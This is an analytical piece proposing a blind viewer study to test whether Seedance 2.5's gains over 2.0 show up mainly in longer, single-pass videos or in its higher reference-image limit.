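ByteDance or a leaderboard could find out fairly cheaply whether version 2.5's advantage appears only in longer videos. They would need perhaps 200 scripts for 30-second scenes, some with cuts and some without, and three versions of each scene:

1. Seedance 2.5 makes the whole scene in a single pass.
2. Seedance 2.0 makes 15 seconds and extends the clip by another 15.
3. Seedance 2.5 also makes the scene in two 15-second parts.

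Viewers would compare these versions without knowing how they were made. They would also compare only the first ten seconds of each, to measure basic quality with the same people and scenes. With 1,500 votes on each comparison, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if the same viewers vote many times.

If viewers chose version 2.5 over 2.0 about 52% of the time for the first ten seconds and 70% for the full scene, current leaderboards would be missing a large improvement. If the full-scene figure stayed near 52%, the longer clip would save work without making a better film. The third version would help explain a large gap. If Seedance 2.5 did equally well in one pass and in two parts, the improvement would come from better extension or better pictures rather than from single-pass generation.

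Testers should include failed clips, because customers pay for those too. If voters compared only the best of ten attempts from each model, the results would not show how often a face changes in the 28th second.

Reference files need a separate vote, in which viewers see the files and judge how well each clip uses them. The organisers could give both versions the same nine images, the most that Seedance 2.0 accepts, and then give version 2.5 all 30. If version 2.5 won only with 30 images, its advantage would come from the higher limit. If it also won with nine, ByteDance would have improved how the model uses each file. Li and colleagues' overall scores suggest a small gain, but an AI judge gave those scores, not viewers.

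More votes on the existing boards would help measure basic quality. Artificial Analysis also plans separate rankings by category once each has enough votes. If version 2.5 were level with 2.0 on faces, light and sound but well ahead on stories with several scenes, that would suggest what a longer test might find. A lead in every category would mean the October vote had underestimated the improvement in ordinary clips.
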